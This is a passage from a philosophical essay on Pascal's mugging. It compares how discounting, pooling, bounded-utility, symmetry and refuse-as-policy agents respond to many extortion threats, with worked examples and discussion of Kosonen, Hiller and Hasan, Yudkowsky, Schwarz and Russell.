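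This holds if H is large enough. An agent that leaves m muggers unpaid spends $10 × (n − m). If m is 3 or more, it also counts an expected loss of about m × H ÷ 2,000,000. When H is $100 million, each unpaid mugger adds $50 to that loss, and paying one costs only $10, so the agent keeps paying until two are left. An expected-utility maximiser would pay those two as well, so the threshold saves the agent $20, however many muggers there are.

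With smaller harms, a pooling agent may pay when a maximiser would not. If H is $10 million, each threat has an expected loss of $5, so a maximiser won't pay $10 to remove it. A pooling agent that faces three such muggers can either accept an expected loss of $15 or pay $10 and ignore the remaining danger, so it pays one of them. With five muggers, it would have to pay $30 to avoid an expected loss of $25, so it would refuse them all.

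The agent behaves this way if it counts the whole joint probability once it reaches t, as Kosonen's stochastic discounting requires. Under tail discounting, it counts only the excess over t. Three threats then count as 0.5 in a million, so paying one mugger removes an expected loss of $5 if H is $10 million, or $50 if H is $100 million. A tail discounter therefore pays nobody when H is below about $20 million, and pays n − 2 muggers when H is above that. The table shows what each agent pays in total.

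| Agent | 3 muggers, H = $10 million | 3 muggers, H = $100 million | 1,000 muggers, H = $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounts threats one at a time | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Pools, with stochastic discounting | $10 | $10 | $9,980 |
| Pools, with tail discounting | $0 | $10 | $9,980 |
| Maximises expected utility | $0 | $30 | $10,000 |

The agent in the first row saves its money but runs a 1-in-2,000 risk of losing $100 million when it faces the thousand muggers.

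A pooling agent may be able to bargain. It always leaves two muggers unpaid, and each mugger would rather accept $9 than get nothing, so unconnected muggers might bid the price down. A gang could agree to hold out for $10. But if its members also act on one leader's orders, their threats share a cause, and the agent may be able to ignore them all.

### Recruits and impostors

Two muggers who get nothing from a pooling agent can make money by recruiting a third, and each further recruit brings in another $10. An agent that ignores magic is no safer from this, because a mugger who can't raise the stakes without limit can still raise the joint probability of harm by recruiting people with ordinary weapons. Kaczmarek concedes that ignoring outlandish possibilities doesn't make anyone immune to exploitation, since even the warlord with the medicine could be lying.

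An extorter can pretend to be many people more easily than he can recruit them. Suppose one man sends the agent a thousand letters under different names. If a thousand people had written them, the joint probability of harm would be 1 in 2,000. If one man wrote them all, suppose it is only 1 in 2 million. The agent doesn't know which is true, but if it thinks there is slightly more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that the letters have separate authors, the joint probability reaches t. With a million letters, a chance of about 1 in 800,000 would be enough. The trick has limits, because a sensible agent would also find a million letters more suspicious than a thousand. Still, the agent would do well to find out who wrote the letters before it pays anyone.

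Proposals for discounting in AI agents have said little about this problem. In *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan recommends that such agents discard outcomes below a cut-off, and notes that many improbable outcomes can together account for all of the probability. The preprint takes its remedy from Smith's 2014 article, which is to keep the cut-off no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome. That doesn't help against a crowd of muggers. Even with two million independent threats, there is a 37% chance that nobody attacks, so a cut-off of 1 in a million easily meets this condition and the agent can still discard every attack separately. Razdan leaves threats that arise over long periods to future work.

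### The mugger's Boss

A mugger may also simply announce that he has accomplices. Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue Bostrom's dialogue along these lines. Their Pascal refuses to name a single probability that would cover every promise. Instead he offers a function. If the mugger promises x days of bliss, the probability that he delivers them is

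1 ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

For one day, this is about 1 in a billion. For very large promises, doubling the number of days roughly halves the probability, so no promise is ever worth as much as a millionth of a day. Pascal doesn't know what the mugger will promise, so he guesses that a promise of x days has a probability of 1/2ˣ. The value of the whole offer is then

Σ x ÷ [2ˣ × 10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

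where the sum runs over every whole number of days from 1 upwards. It comes to about two billionths of a day, and Pascal keeps his wallet.

The mugger now introduces his Boss. Whenever he would promise x days, she will have 2ˣ other muggers silently promise the same. If Pascal trusts them as much as he trusts the first mugger, he has to multiply each term by 2ˣ, which cancels the 2ˣ already there:

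Σ x ÷ [10⁶ × (x + 1,000)]

The terms approach a millionth of a day rather than zero, so the sum grows without limit. Pascal gives the story about the Boss a probability of only 1 in 10¹⁸, but dividing an infinite sum by 10¹⁸ leaves it infinite.

Pascal then changes his function to 1 ÷ [10⁶ × (2ˣ + 1,000)], which falls much faster. Even if the Boss has all the muggers she claims, the offer is now worth only about a twenty-millionth of a day. The mugger objects that this is ad hoc, because Pascal was content with his first function and replaced it only because it would have cost him his wallet. The Boss could also respond by claiming 4ˣ extra muggers, which would make the new sum grow without limit too.

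Pascal sees four possible responses, none of them satisfactory. If he assigns every promise the same probability, the mugger can promise enough to outweigh it. If he uses a function that lowers the probability only as fast as the promises rise, the Boss defeats it. He can keep switching to steeper functions, but he has no independent reason to do so. Or he can refuse to give any probabilities, but then it is unclear why he should give them for anything else.

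A discounter can escape more easily. The extra muggers exist only if the story about the Boss is true, so the probability that any of them delivers cannot exceed 10⁻¹⁸. That is far below even Monton's threshold, so the discounter can ignore them all, whether there are ten or 2ˣ. Invented accomplices are therefore a greater danger to a maximiser with unbounded utility than to an agent that pools. The maximiser is at risk even without meeting a mugger. Hiller and Hasan's mugger invites readers to imagine that he is secretly the next person they will talk to, and to give that person their wallet.

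### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan's own answer doesn't use a threshold. In it, a stranger asks Pascal what might happen if he declines. One of the other muggers might give him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for declining, which is absurd, but no more absurd than the original offer. The stranger argues that for every far-fetched reward for paying, there is an equally likely and equally large reward for refusing, so Pascal can ignore both. The mugger's trick is to draw attention only to the rewards for paying. The argument resembles the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager, that a different god might reward different beliefs. Yudkowsky's example in *Pascal's Mugging* is a "Professor God" who admits only atheists to heaven.

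The mugger replies that anyone can divide a large probability into tiny ones. Pascal might fear that the mugger is about to knock him out, but the blow could fall at any of quadrillions of instants, each with a minute probability. The stranger answers that stepping back makes a blow at any of those instants less likely and creates no equal danger, so Pascal should count each possibility, however small. An agent that reasons like this never compares threats with a threshold, so it doesn't need to pool them. But it treats muggers with ordinary weapons as any maximiser would, and pays all thousand of them when H is $100 million.

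Refusing a far-fetched offer makes sense only if the possible rewards for paying and for refusing cancel almost exactly. Bostrom's mugger offers Pascal 10¹⁸ happy days, with a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, for a wallet worth one day. Pascal should refuse only if refusing is at least 99% as likely as paying to bring the same reward. If the mugger offered 10²⁰ days at the same probability, the threshold would rise to 99.99%.

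Hiller and Hasan argue that the mugger's words give Pascal no reason to favour paying over refusing. A being with unlimited powers would be unlikely to want a wallet, so asking for one is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. This is convincing about how likely the powers are, but Pascal's choice also depends on what the mugger would do if he had them. Someone who has promised to reward payment seems at least slightly more likely to reward payment than refusal. Even if Pascal knows too little about such beings to tell which reward is more probable, that doesn't show that the two are equally probable, and the argument needs them to be very nearly equal.

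Stronger evidence would upset the balance completely. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up to Yudkowsky's post, a shabby stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives for $5, then snaps his fingers and conjures a giant silhouette. The follow-up argues against giving such offers a probability so low that no evidence could raise it enough to matter. The same case counts against symmetry, because nobody has put on a comparable display for a being that rewards refusal. Hiller and Hasan seem willing to accept this. Their stranger says that if the two sides were not equivalent, "then maybe he should take your offer".

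Symmetry is also hard to find in less fantastic cases. Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021) describes a mugger who relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and realistic estimates of how everyday acts could affect it. Hiller and Hasan reply that at least some of those risks are symmetrical, and concede that their answer works only for those that are. The threats in the publisher's letters are clearly not symmetrical. Somebody might attack her for withdrawing the book, but the dangers cancel only if about as many people have threatened to do that.

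### Limiting what is at stake

Bounded utility limits how much a crowd can extort without requiring any symmetry. Let D be the difference between the highest and lowest utility an agent can have, and P the joint probability of harm. Even if a single successful mugger would take the agent from the best possible outcome to the worst, refusing the whole crowd costs it at most

D × P

in expected utility. It would never pay the muggers more than that in total.

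Suppose D is equivalent to $100 million. One mugger with a 1-in-2-million chance of carrying out his threat can extract at most $50, three independent muggers $150, a thousand about $50,000, and two million about $63 million. The Boss's accomplices, whose threats all depend on one story with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, can together extract at most a ten-billionth of a dollar, however many accomplices she claims to have.

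A bounded agent also has no reason to treat the third mugger differently from the first two. Removing a threat of probability p is worth at most D × p, whether or not there are other threats. If D were $10 million, this limit would be $5, and the agent would refuse to pay $10 to any mugger, however many there were.

But with D at $100 million, the agent pays all thousand muggers in the earlier table, two more than a pooling discounter does. A bound protects the agent from threats with enormous stakes but doesn't stop ordinary extortion. Kosonen adds that a very high bound doesn't even prevent Pascal's mugging. If the mugger's probability is 10⁻¹⁶, the agent can still hand over its wallet when D is more than 10¹⁶ times what the wallet is worth. Kosonen also shows that bounded utility conflicts with the welfare of the people affected if value is additive, meaning that an outcome is as good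 as the sum of the welfare in it. An agent who accepts both will sometimes choose a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

### Refusing as a policy

So far the agent has taken the threats as given, but muggers decide whether to make a threat, and they usually make one to get paid. Soares and Fallenstein's *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers a blackmailer who can predict how an agent will respond. The blackmailer threatens only agents that would pay, so anyone building an agent that might meet such a blackmailer should build one that refuses.

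*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2017) gives an example in which a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and the agent $1 million if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program herself. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. She knows that an agent that compares its options after the program has started will pay $1,000 to save $1 million. The paper recommends a theory on which the agent instead considers what would happen if its decision procedure led it to pay or to refuse. If the procedure leads it to refuse, she almost certainly never starts the program.

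Their agent takes the blackmailer's mistakes into account. Suppose she wrongly expects payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of refusing then has an expected cost of $900, while a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses even after the program has started. If the error rate were 0.11%, the expected cost of refusing would be $1,100 and the agent would pay.

The same reasoning applies to the thousand muggers with H at $100 million. Let e be the probability that a mugger makes his threat even though the agent's policy is to refuse. Paying costs $10 per mugger, while refusing has an expected cost of e × $50, so refusing is better if e is below 20%. The number of muggers doesn't affect this, and recruits and false names earn nothing from an agent known to refuse. If e is 1%, a maximiser that always refuses has an expected loss of $500 and saves the $10,000 it would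 otherwise pay. The policy has a further advantage for a pooling agent if no more than two muggers threaten anyway, because their joint probability of harm is then below t.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that refusing is irrational once a threat has arrived. In his example, a person can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. He thinks the person should obviously pay, even if a policy of refusing might have prevented the blackmail, because "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table". The post *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* describes the debate as an impasse in which each side holds to its intuitions, and suggests treating such refusals as commitments.

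Schwarz's example assumes that the person is certain never to be in a similar situation again. An agent that faces many muggers can't assume that. If it publicly refuses the first one, it accepts an expected loss of $50 to save $10, which leaves it $40 worse off. It comes out ahead if the refusal deters more than four others who would each have taken $10. So the agent may have a reason to refuse even on Schwarz's view that only the effects of the choice count. Schwarz also suggests that pride could lead an agent to refuse. An agent that minds giving in as much as losing another $50 will refuse the $10 demand without any new theory of rational choice. He thinks that whether agents that refuse do better over a lifetime depends on their environment, since somebody could set out to punish exactly those agents.

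Enormous threats are a problem for the policy. If publication in the blackmail case cost the agent $1 trillion instead of $1 million, refusing would be better only if the blackmailer made fewer than one mistake in a billion. No believable error rate is low enough for Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens 3↑↑↑↑3 victims, so an agent with unbounded utility would still need a threshold or some other defence.

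The policy also doesn't appeal to an agent that welcomes muggers. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), another sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a friend warns Pascal about a gang that preys on maximisers with unbounded utility. Pascal is delighted, because each mugger who promises him happy days gives him 99 more of them in expectation, even after he accounts for losing his wallet. Accepting the offer still maximises expected utility if he makes a binding plan the day before. By his own standards, he would therefore be worse off if he frightened such muggers away.

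Pascal's friend suggests that he allow for his own mistakes in judging probabilities. In one of Russell's models, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal can only guess which sort he has met. Each mugger promises enough that, by Pascal's guess, he can expect a 50% profit on his wallet. If he guesses the higher figure, the offer is worth only about three quarters of the wallet. If he guesses the lower one, the mugger has to promise so much that the offer is worth more than 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore plan to turn away the muggers who seem more honest and pay the ones who seem less honest. Russell's other model allows larger corrections, but they are always finite, so a big enough promise still makes paying worthwhile.

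Finally, a policy of refusing doesn't reduce dangers that don't respond to incentives, such as chemicals in drinking water or falling asteroids. Some people are as hard to deter, perhaps because they have committed in advance to attacking or are too angry to care whether anyone gives in. An agent has to treat them like natural hazards and add up the risks. Suppose a reputation for ignoring threats would have deterred nine in ten of the publisher's letter-writers. The remaining 200,000 would still give her about a 9.5% chance of at least one attack, which is far too high to ignore. But her expected loss would be $10,000, half the cost of withdrawing the book, so she could take the danger seriously and still publish.
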